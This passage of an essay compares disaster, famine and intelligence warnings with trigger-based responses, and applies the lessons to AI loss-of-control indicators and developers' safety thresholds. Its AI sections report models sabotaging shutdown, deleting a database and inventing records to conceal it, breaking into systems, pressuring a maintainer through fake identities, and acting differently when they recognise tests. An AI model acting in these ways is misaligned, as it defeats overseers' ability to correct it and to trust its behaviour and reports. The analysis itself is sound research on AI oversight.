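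In the Ahr valley, the forecasts also changed during the final hours. On the afternoon of 14 July, the state environment agency predicted that the river would rise above five metres at Altenahr, well over the record of 3.7 metres set in 2016. It then lowered the forecast before raising it again. These changes would have given an official who distrusted uncertain forecasts reasons to wait all evening. The district ordered people near the river to leave only after 11 p.m., when the flood had already hit villages upstream.

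Many residents who were warned of the July 2021 flood in Germany did not understand how bad it would be. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, surveyed about 1,300 people in the affected areas. Roughly a third had received no warning. Of those who had, 85% did not expect a very severe flood, and 46% did not know how to protect themselves. The people who died could not take part, so the survey may understate both problems. Residents who received no warning needed a working siren or phone alert. For those who were warned, a description of water reaching the upper floors could have helped more than a precise probability.

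### The warnings before September 11

On 6 August 2001, the CIA gave President George W. Bush a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, but gave no date, target or probability. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix had suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. In mid-August, authorities in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who had been learning to fly a large jet. Nobody put these facts together before the attacks of September 11, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

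*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), from the official inquiry, identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and calls the first the most important. Some officials had imagined terrorists using a plane as a weapon, but the CIA's counterterrorism analysts had not worked through how such an attack would happen and what signs would come before it. If they had, a suspected terrorist who wanted to fly large jets would have been an obvious indicator.

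In this case a story would have helped analysts to recognise evidence, whereas at Pinatubo it helped to persuade people. The commission therefore recommended that agencies routinely imagine surprise attacks, derive indicators from them and look for those indicators. Easterly's proposal for a weekly council on AI risks follows similar reasoning.

But a lack of imagination does not explain the whole failure. The CIA knew that two men linked to al-Qaeda had probably come to the United States, but it did not make sure the FBI found out in time. The men later took part in the hijackings, and agents could have searched for them without knowing anything about the plot. Analysts who had imagined attacks with planes would also have imagined attacks with truck bombs, poison gas and many other weapons. They could not have investigated them all equally, so they would have needed some idea of how likely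 each one was to choose between them.

### What research on warnings of war adds

*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) compares warnings about several conflicts since the 1990s, building on Meyer and Otto's view of a warning as an attempt to persuade. The book gives weight to the credibility of the source, the receptiveness of the recipient, and whether the warning includes something the recipient could do. The same message can therefore persuade one official but not another.

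The best-known warning before the Rwandan genocide shows how these conditions can conflict. On 11 January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained militia fighters. The informant had been ordered to register the Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. Dallaire proposed to seize a hidden store of weapons within 36 hours.

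The cable included a causal story, a figure and a specific action, but UN headquarters refused permission for the raid. Dallaire could not confirm that the informant was honest, and said the tip might be a trap. After the deaths of peacekeepers and American soldiers in Somalia in 1993, officials in New York also feared another failed military operation. The genocide began in April and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody knows whether the raid would have prevented it, but the refusal shows that a vivid and practical warning can still fail if the recipient fears the response more than the danger.

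### Testing the rival explanations

The table compares the volcanoes, droughts, floods and September 11 attacks on three possible influences.

| Case | Understanding of the harm | Earlier disaster in people's minds | Money and plans | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, 1985 | Good among scientists, poor in Armero's government | A recent minor flood | Unfinished plan | Almost none in Armero |
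| Pinatubo, 1991 | Improved by briefings and the film | Ruiz, mainly among scientists | Plans made within weeks, with military help | Large evacuation |
| Somalia, 2011 | Good among analysts | Famine of the early 1990s | Falling funds and little access | Mostly after the famine declaration |
| Somalia, 2017 | Good among analysts and donors | Famine of 2011 | Flexible funds | Earlier, but still late |
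| Floods, 2021 | Poor among many residents | Smaller flood of 2016 | Plans that often required near certainty | Late in the worst-hit areas |
| September 11, 2001 | Poor on the method of attack | Attacks on US targets abroad | Few domestic measures | Little inside the US |

A better understanding of how the harm would happen could explain why responses to the volcano warnings differed, but hardly why responses to the drought warnings did. Such understanding seems to matter most when the people who must act have never seen a similar danger. Donors already knew what a famine was, so another description could add less.

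Memory as an explanation fits both pairs, because the responses to Pinatubo and to the drought of 2016–17 each followed a well-known disaster. According to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*, the Ruiz disaster reshaped disaster management in Colombia and internationally. But memory can also mislead people. Officials in Armero had a minor flood in mind, and residents of the Ahr valley could reasonably have expected a flood like the one in 2016. Memories of its mission in Somalia made the UN more reluctant to act in Rwanda.

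The role of trust is harder to assess. Civil defence authorities trusted the scientists at Pinatubo, but many residents suspected the scientists of ignorance, of seeking publicity or of serving the US military. People may have left because they trusted a local leader or because an official told them to go, rather than because they believed the scientists' account. If so, a causal narrative can lead to action even when most of the people in danger never accept it, as long as officials do.

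The expense or risk of acting probably mattered in every case. Colombia's government did not want to pay for an evacuation that might prove unnecessary, and donors to Somalia did not want their aid to reach al Shabaab. A story can make the loss from inaction feel more real, but it does not reduce the expense or risk of acting. Flexible funds make acting easier by removing a delay. Some aid agencies now go further and release money automatically when an indicator crosses an agreed threshold.

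These cases suggest that a causal narrative can help people recognise an unfamiliar danger and choose a sensible response, but that people also need the means to act and a reason to accept the sacrifices involved. Six cases cannot show how much each of these matters, especially as several usually change together. The successful response at Pinatubo, for example, had the help of a film, military helicopters, a trusted group of scientists and a recent disaster to learn from.

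### The warnings that history forgets

These cases also give a distorted picture of warnings, because researchers write far more about disasters than about dangers that caused no harm. Suppose officials ignore warnings at 40 restless volcanoes, each with a 25% chance of erupting. On average, ten will erupt. Historians will study those ten disasters and find a clear warning before each one, but they will probably overlook the other 30 volcanoes, where officials ignored equally good warnings and nothing happened.

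Ignoring the warnings may still have been a mistake, since a 25% chance of thousands of deaths justifies a lot of precaution. But we can't tell from the ten disasters alone how often such warnings come true, or how great a burden it would be to heed them all. In 1976, the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved about 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for several months, but no major eruption came. Volcanologists were wary of false alarms for years afterwards, and those at Pinatubo worried about causing another. Newhall writes that the rising magma there could have stalled at any time until the end of May.

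Comparing Ruiz with Pinatubo is better than studying Ruiz alone, because it includes a warning that people heeded. But both volcanoes erupted. A fairer test of what makes people heed warnings would include volcanoes that became restless but did not erupt, and would examine what officials did before anyone knew the outcome.

Hindsight is another source of distortion, because people who know that a disaster happened will probably overestimate how clearly the evidence pointed to it. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) found a similar effect when people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how likely each possible outcome had been. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third on average. Those who had been told that the British won put it at more than half, even though they were asked to judge from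 the events before the outcome.

Roberta Wohlstetter wrote in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the 1941 Japanese attack on the US fleet, that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the attack, American analysts had to pick out the signals that mattered from many that pointed elsewhere. The 9/11 Commission quoted Wohlstetter as a caution about its own work.

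Pinatubo shows how the outcome can change the way people read a record of warnings. In August 1990, a nun and local residents reported rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide on the volcano. A team from the Philippine institute investigated and told the provincial governor that these had nothing to do with volcanic activity. In May 1991, a foreign expert advised that the earthquakes were "not very dangerous", but the scientists had other evidence by then and set this advice aside. If thousands had died in June, investigators would surely have treated the nun's report as the missed warning and the two reassurances as proof of incompetence.

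Hindsight may also affect judgements of Somalia. In a 2012 report for the think tank Chatham House, Bailey wrote that the 2011 famine "should not have come as a surprise". That is reasonable, given eleven months of warnings. But the March alert warned of famine in a worst case that included poor rains, and good rains might have made it look like a false alarm. Donors can fairly be blamed for not preparing for a possible famine, but not for failing to know that it would happen.

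### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Fear of false alarms affected decisions at both volcanoes. The evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed, and the effect seems to be smaller than officials often assume.

The strongest evidence that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings comes from tornadoes in the United States. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. The study controlled for tornado strength and other influences, but did not observe whether people had stopped heeding warnings. Some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

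False alarms seem to do less harm to hurricane warnings than to tornado warnings. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The first had led to evacuations that many people turned out not to need, but few gave this as a reason for their decision about the second. People have days to watch a hurricane approach and judge the danger themselves, whereas they may have only minutes before a tornado and so depend more on the official warning.

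*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that varied the rate of false alarms between groups. Participants decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did not and the roads froze. A computer recommended when to salt. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, probably because a system that rarely raises false alarms also misses more of the freezing nights. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions and made people more willing to follow the advice.

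That last result suggests that officials can protect their credibility by giving probabilities. If no eruption comes, people have less reason to feel misled if they were told the chance was 25% than if they were told it was certain. But participants in the experiment made many similar decisions with small stakes and could learn from the results, whereas a mayor may face a restless volcano only once.

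It may also help to explain in advance that a warning could be a false alarm. At Pinatubo, the scientists asked officials to accept that there might be one or two false alarms. At a briefing in Zambales province, a nun who worked with people living on the volcano replied that they would gladly accept a premature warning and worried more about a late one. But the mayor of nearby Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting when they left Clark Air Base.

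In July 1992, a new lava dome began to grow inside the crater, and the scientists raised the alert to level 5, the highest, because this was technically an eruption. The dome grew for more than three months but threatened nobody outside the crater, and residents could not see it. Punongbayan and colleagues think that keeping the alert so high probably reduced the trust the scientists had earned in 1991. In December, the scientists changed the scale so that level 5 meant a hazardous explosive eruption and a growing dome justified only level 4.

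## Can indicators with agreed responses work without a story?

A trigger leaves even less room for judgement than the alert scale at Pinatubo, because it fixes the response as well as the meaning of the reading. Advocates of triggers consider this an advantage.

In a crisis, the person who has to decide has little time, poor information and several reasons to wait. If people agree on the response beforehand, they can argue about it once, calmly, before anyone knows whose budget or reputation will suffer. The official who later sees the reading doesn't have to understand the danger or imagine a disaster. If there had been an agreed rule to evacuate Armero whenever ash fell on the town, the mayor's mistake about the speed of the mud would have mattered much less.

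Designers can also test a trigger on past data and count how often it would have missed a disaster or raised a false alarm. And a trigger can release money sooner. Aid agencies usually have to show that people are suffering before they can raise funds. A summary of research for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that arranging money in advance and releasing it with a data-driven trigger removes this delay.

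### The 2020 floods in Bangladesh

The Jamuna river in northern Bangladesh floods every year, and severely about once in five years. In June 2020, UN agencies and the Red Cross agreed a plan for the next severe flood, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020). It had two triggers, both based on forecasts for a single gauging station:

- **Readiness:** a forecast ten days ahead gives a chance of more than 50% that the river will carry over 100,000 cubic metres of water a second during a three-day period.
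- **Action:** a forecast five days ahead shows the water rising more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

The readiness trigger pairs a probability with an agreed response. Under the plan, 50% was already high enough to act on, so nobody had to decide that in July. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had set aside $5.34 million and had its letters of approval ready to send.

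The forecast crossed the first threshold on 4 July, eight days after the UN's relief chief approved the plan. The fund released $5.2 million, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits*, from the World Food Programme (WFP), describes this as the fastest allocation in the fund's history. The forecast crossed the second threshold on 11 July, and WFP then sent 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks' spending on food) to the mobile wallets of 23,434 poor households. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauging station. After the previous year's flood, cash from the same fund had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

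In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) measured the effects by comparing 6,803 households that the WFP had chosen to pay with 2,235 that it had left out. The WFP made all its payments through one mobile-money company, so it left out people on the same lists, often in the same villages, who had no working account with that company.

| Outcome | Not paid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
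| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Most of these figures come from a telephone survey about three months after the payments. The large difference in hunger comes from a smaller survey two months later, which relied on people's memories of the flood. The study was not a randomised trial, and the paid households had slightly more schooling. The gains in children's meals and life satisfaction were similar among people with no schooling, so education probably doesn't explain them. But the study can't show that money before a flood does more good than the same money just after it.

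When the WFP phoned households to check their accounts, it did not tell them that a flood was coming. The payment may have helped people prepare because they could now afford food and transport, or because they took it as a sign that somebody expected a bad flood. Pople and colleagues could not separate these two effects. Either way, more people prepared even though nobody had given them a new account of the danger. But people beside the Jamuna already know what a flood does, so this is weak evidence about how people would respond to unfamiliar dangers.

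The planners knew that their triggers would sometimes be wrong. In about 40% of past cases, the action trigger would have followed the readiness trigger. In 30%, only the readiness trigger would have been met, and in the rest, the action trigger would have been met without earlier notice. About three in seven readiness alarms would therefore have been false. This was tolerable because readiness mainly meant checking lists and phoning people. Even a mistaken payment would have gone to poor families, who spent most of the money on food.

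### The countercyclical capital buffer

Bank regulators also have a formula that turns a reading into a response, but they don't treat it as binding. The formula guides the countercyclical capital buffer that banks build up in good times. The reading is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of lending to GDP minus that ratio's long-term trend. If lending equals 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points. A large gap may be a sign that borrowers are taking on more debt than the economy can support.

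BIS's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* contains the international version of the guide, which the Basel Committee of bank regulators agreed in 2010. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* applies it to a national measure of lending. The buffer is a percentage of a bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are:

- If the gap is 2 points or less, the guide is 0%.
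- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the guide is 0.3125 × gap − 0.625.
- If the gap is above 10 points, the guide is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 points gives a rate of 0.3125 × 6 − 0.625, or 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. The guide's maximum is 2.5%, but the German authorities can legally set a higher rate when the gap exceeds 10 points.

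The European Systemic Risk Board told national authorities in its recommendation, ESRB (2014), that the guide should not set the capital buffer automatically or bind their decisions, mainly because the credit-to-GDP gap works better in some countries and periods than in others. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a Bank for International Settlements article, defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises, but accepts that many of the criticisms of it have merit.

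One weakness is that the trend depends on past lending. Suppose a boom raises the trend to 180% of GDP and a crash then cuts lending to 160%, leaving a gap of −20 points. If the trend stayed at 180%, lending could grow by 22% of GDP before the guide rose above zero, even if the new loans were reckless.

The ECB (2019) calls the resulting practice "guided discretion", in which authorities look at the guide, then at other evidence, and then decide. The guide seems to have had little influence. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund) finds that European authorities followed neither the Basel guide nor the other indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board had recommended. Because the guide was not binding, the Central European countries that had no buffer to release when the pandemic began had broken no rule. A binding formula might not have helped them, because after the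 lending boom of the 2000s it could also have set their buffers at zero.

The difference from Bangladesh is partly that flood forecasts have more evidence behind them. Forecasters learn within days whether a flood forecast was right, and Bangladesh has invested in river forecasting for decades. A country may go a generation between banking crises, so its regulators can rarely check their formula. Banks and borrowers also have a reason to resist an unnecessary buffer, because it can make loans more expensive, whereas few people object to an unnecessary payment to a poor family.

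### Warning levels for loss of control of AI

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a warning scale for loss of control of AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to detect preparations for an attack. Analysts first list the behaviour that would be worrying, and then look for evidence of it. The framework has seven indicators:

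- **Scheming:** the AI system pursues a hidden goal while appearing to obey.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** it systematically creates false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, tools or help that nobody allowed it.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues a goal that matched its designers' intentions in training but not elsewhere.
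- **Drift:** its behaviour gradually becomes less safe in use.

Researchers had already seen examples of all seven. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide what it had done.

The scale combines such evidence into six levels:

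| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No examples of any indicator |
| 1 | Examples only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
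| 5 | Control has failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large |

In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent disclosures at Level 2. The first was the Hugging Face break-in. The second was Anthropic's report that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The third, from the UK AI Security Institute, was that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

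This rating is hard to reconcile with the scale. The think tank found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the British case, and the scale lists three indicators in one case as a sign of Level 4. The coding assistant's deletion of the database also showed three indicators, and did measurable harm, months before the scale existed. Level 2 is still defensible, because the incidents were few and the scale doesn't specify how many of the signs a level requires. But two careful readers could place the same incident two levels apart, whereas they would get the same reading from a river gauge.

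The scale does not require anyone to act at any level. The August analysis asks policymakers and developers to "pay attention, ask questions" and help to clarify what happened. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that Level 4 begins where people may no longer be able to reverse the damage, and presents the levels as a guide to when policymakers should intervene. A government could attach mandatory responses to the levels, for example by requiring independent inspection of any developer whose systems reached Level 3. It would have to choose a low level, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 such systems may already be in wide use. It would also have to decide who judges which level a system has reached.

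### Canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to choose earlier indicators. They name these after the canaries that warned coal miners of bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Choose an event to watch for, and ask experts what still prevents it. Each obstacle becomes a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each milestone to every other milestone that it would help researchers to reach.
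3. Pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, and those that block the only route to an important one. These are the canaries.

One of their examples is the use of AI to manipulate voters. People who run online campaigns might report that voters stop talking to an automated account once they realise what it is. Better language skills would then be a milestone, and experts could work out which advances in language processing would come first. Chatbots have since become far more fluent, so this canary would have signalled a warning, but it doesn't measure whether elections have become easier to manipulate.

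The other example is AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills that most work requires. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about the limits of AI at the time, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves to illustrate the method. They used it to suggest three canaries, including "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. Arrows led from flexible memory to several other abilities, such as learning continuously from new data.

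A government could not attach a response to such a canary without a test for it, because nobody could otherwise say when a model had acquired flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone want a canary to start a public debate while there is still time to influence the technology, and do not propose a fixed response. They accept that some advances may follow a canary too quickly for this, and that a good map of milestones could also help developers reach them sooner. They would rather watch a few canaries that turn out not to matter than miss an important one.

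### Developers' thresholds

AI companies have come closest to real triggers. In their safety frameworks, they name dangerous capabilities, describe how they will test for them, and promise safeguards once a model has those capabilities. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. OpenAI's thresholds are "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels" so that it has time to prepare.

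In 2025 outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks, including the indicators in them, against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

Some of the triggers have worked. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its third level of safeguards, which included stronger filters against questions about weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. The threshold for these safeguards was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. In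 one of the company's trials, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definite proof.

Both companies acted while the reading was still unclear, as a cautious user of the cost-loss rule would. The alarms may have been false, given the results of the later laboratory trial with novices. But the safeguards were a small burden compared with the possible harm, and both companies could still release their products.

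Commitments that could have required larger sacrifices proved less durable. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In May, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider theft that its new security measures had to prevent. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Its new policy provides for a delay if Anthropic believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company argued that pausing would achieve little while competitors continued, and that it had often been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

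Not every change weakened a framework. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its own to cover models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. But each company that made a promise also ran the tests and could change the terms. In Bangladesh these roles were separate. A team led by the Red Crescent watched the forecasts, a UN fund held the money, and other agencies spent it, so none of them could save money for itself by deciding that the river was too low to trigger the response.

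### When people need the causal account

Critics object that nobody can choose an indicator without a story, so a trigger only leaves the story unstated. The planners in Bangladesh had to believe that high water at one station meant flooding in the villages, that floods made poor families skip meals and lose animals, and that giving them cash a few days earlier would prevent some of this. If the planners had thought most of the harm came from disease weeks later, they would have needed a different response and perhaps a different indicator. Bank regulators face the same problem. Basel rules published by the BIS also let them apply a buffer to one kind of lending, such as mortgages, but to use it well they need an account of which loans are likely to cause a crisis.

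AI companies' choices support the objection. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could measure how well a model changes people's minds, but no test score could have settled their disagreement about whether this belonged among the most severe dangers that such a framework should track.

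Defenders of triggers can accept all this and reply that people need the causal account when they design the trigger, not when the alarm sounds. An electrician must know how an overloaded wire starts a fire, but a fuse will protect a family that doesn't. The Bangladesh scheme is good evidence for this reply, since nobody had to persuade the fund on 4 July that floods cause hunger.

The reply is weaker when the designers' account may be wrong or out of date. Suppose a government had planned a response for when a model crossed a threshold on the virology test. Only someone who knew why the designers chose that test would have seen that the later trial with novices mattered. An official who knew only that a model had crossed the threshold could not have judged whether to keep the response in place.

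The cost of the response matters too. People will let a formula trigger a $53 payment to a poor family. They are much less likely to let one stop a company from training its next model, because investors, customers and perhaps a government would demand to know why. The capital buffer and Anthropic's promise to pause suggest that people reopen the argument when a response becomes expensive. An agreed trigger may shorten that argument by putting the burden of justification on those who want to ignore it, but those who want to follow it will still need to explain what they think would happen without the response.

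### Gaming and uncovered dangers

Banks and AI developers, unlike the Jamuna River, can change their behavior because they are being measured. The Bundesbank's measure covers loans from domestic banks and similar institutions, so it would miss lending that moves to investment funds. An AI developer can make a model look less capable by testing it carelessly or giving it too few attempts.

Models may also behave differently when they are tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that models often recognised safety tests and were less likely to misbehave covertly as a result. A good result may therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that it noticed the test. In another study, models learned to manipulate susceptible users even when these were only 2% of the total, while behaving properly with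 the rest. A test with 20 randomly chosen users would have about a 67% chance of including no susceptible users.

Even an honestly reported indicator is of little use if the report comes late. Anthropic discovered its three incidents in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, and the earliest incident dated from April. A trigger based on them would have fired about three months after the first incident.

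One remedy is to watch for dangerous conditions as well as dangerous behaviour. In all the incidents covered by the institute's August analysis, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet. A company could agree never to run a test when all three conditions are present. A model could not evade this rule by behaving well when it suspected a test, and nobody would have to judge its intentions. The rule might also have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had come up against the same barrier in its test environment and given up. The weakness was already there, but those models' behaviour would not have revealed it.

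No set of triggers can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. The flood plan would not have helped in an earthquake. Cremer and Whittlestone's method starts from an event that somebody has already named, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems may escape control in ways that nobody has foreseen. A broad measure of trouble, like the ECB's SPOT indicator, can fill part of the gap. For AI, it might count all incidents that developers cannot explain. But nobody could agree in advance on a specific remedy for an unknown problem, so such a measure could at most trigger an investigation. The investigators would then have to work out a causal account of what was going wrong.

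## Does a causal story move people more than a number?

When a response is expensive and nobody has agreed to it in advance, someone has to persuade the people who can order it. Real warnings differ in too many ways to show whether a story persuades people better than a number, but researchers can run experiments that vary the message and keep everything else the same. The results depend on whether the experiment measures attention, memory, belief or action, because a story may do well on one of these and badly on another.

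### Anecdotes and causal narratives

Most of these experiments tested anecdotes, which describe what happened to one person, rather than causal narratives. "Last year's flood drowned a farmer's two cows" is an anecdote. "Heavy rain upstream will raise the river until it breaks the embankment, and water will reach the village by night" is a causal narrative. The anecdote makes the loss vivid but doesn't show how the next flood would happen or where anyone could interrupt it. A causal narrative can leave out victims, as Breeden's account of how defaults in private credit could spread does.

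*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats stories as data about particular events, and narratives as ways of organising how people interpret data.

Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic experts to explain a surge in inflation, then drew each explanation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The households' explanations varied widely, had less detail than the experts' and often blamed politics. *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), says such explanations shape what people expect and how they respond to inflation. This suggests that causal narratives affect beliefs, but not that they do so more than statistics. The best evidence for that comparison comes from experiments with anecdotes, and those findings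 may not apply to causal narratives.

### Attention and memory

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) reports the clearest experiment on memory. In it, 984 online participants learned about three hypothetical products, each with some positive and some negative reviews, and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Every share of positive reviews was equally likely at the start, so a sensible first guess was 50%.

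For one product, each participant then read a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, which was one randomly chosen review with six or seven sentences of detail. In one story, a diner found the fish stale and the waiter rude, and left determined never to return. For the third, they learned nothing more. Participants gave their estimates immediately and again a day later.

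At first, the statistics moved estimates slightly more than the stories did, by an average of 20.6 percentage points against 18.3. A day later, the statistics' effect had shrunk by 73%, to 5.6 points, and the stories' effect by about a third, to 12.3. The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), gives almost the same figures. Participants correctly remembered what kind of information they had received, and whether it was favourable, for 61% of the stories but only 27% of the statistics. Only 7% could repeat the exact statistic.

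Participants had good reason to take a single review seriously. They knew nothing else about the product, so by the rules of probability one random review should have moved their estimate by about 19 points. An official who hears about one AI incident usually has other evidence, so the incident should count for less.

Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between memories. People mix up sets of review counts because they look much alike, while a story has details that set it apart. Their evidence is that the stories' advantage grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six, and that stories lost more of their effect when they resembled each other. Easterly's proposed council on AI risks would discuss a dangerous story every week, so after a few months its members might struggle to tell one account of a cyberattack from another.

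The statistics also did better than the averages suggest among people who remembered the kind of information and its direction. For them, a statistic kept its effect on belief about as well as a story did. An official with the figures on the desk doesn't have to remember them. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) therefore advise giving people statistics close to the moment of decision and stories when there will be a delay.

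In 1994, Baesler and Burgoon tested vivid and plain versions of stories and statistics, measuring beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Statistics were more persuasive overall. Vivid statistics still had an effect after a week, while neither kind of story had one after 48 hours. Other experiments have found that stories last longer. Baesler and Burgoon's participants read only one message, so they had less to confuse it with, which may explain part of the difference.

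The evidence on attention is weaker. Graeber's participants spent a median of 42 seconds on a story and 32 on a statistic, but the stories were several times as long. The experiment also required them to read both. Ministers choose which of many papers to open, and this kind of research can't show whether a story would make them more likely to open a warning.

The usual explanation of why stories persuade is that they absorb listeners, who are then less inclined to argue back. Psychologists call this absorption transportation. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, tested the explanation by pooling earlier experiments. Stories absorbed people more, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of their 0.14 persuasive advantage, on a scale explained below. Few studies were available, so the true share could be larger.

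### Belief, intention and action

Oschatz and Marker's main analysis covers 14 experiments that compared a narrative with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure that sets out reasons and evidence. All but two were about health. Their measure, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A positive d means the narrative was more persuasive.

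| Outcome | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 |

The later measurements came between one day and six months after the message. The narratives' overall lead didn't clearly grow or shrink in that time, which doesn't fit well with narratives being remembered much better.

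These effects are small. If half of the people who read a brochure went for a cancer screening, a d of 0.15 would mean that about 56% of those who heard a story did. The cash payments in Bangladesh made roughly the same difference to whether households prepared for the flood. The figure for behaviour is the most relevant to warnings, but it comes from only four studies with 932 participants, and plausible values range from almost zero to 0.28.

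Experiments that compare narratives specifically with statistics have more mixed results. In 1997 Allen and Preiss pooled the existing research and found statistics slightly more persuasive. Zebregs and colleagues examined outcomes separately in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs* (2015) and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. They suggest that beliefs and attitudes depend more on reasoning, and intentions more on feeling.

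Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally involved, for example because the threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, did not concern health or affected other people. For an official thinking about AI catastrophe, these conditions conflict. The threat is severe, which favours anecdotes, but most versions of it are not about health and the official may see it mainly as a danger to other people, which would favour statistics.

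Environmental messages may be a closer match to warnings about AI, since they often concern large dangers that develop slowly. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that narratives made people see more risk and intend to do more about it. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when they described the local area.

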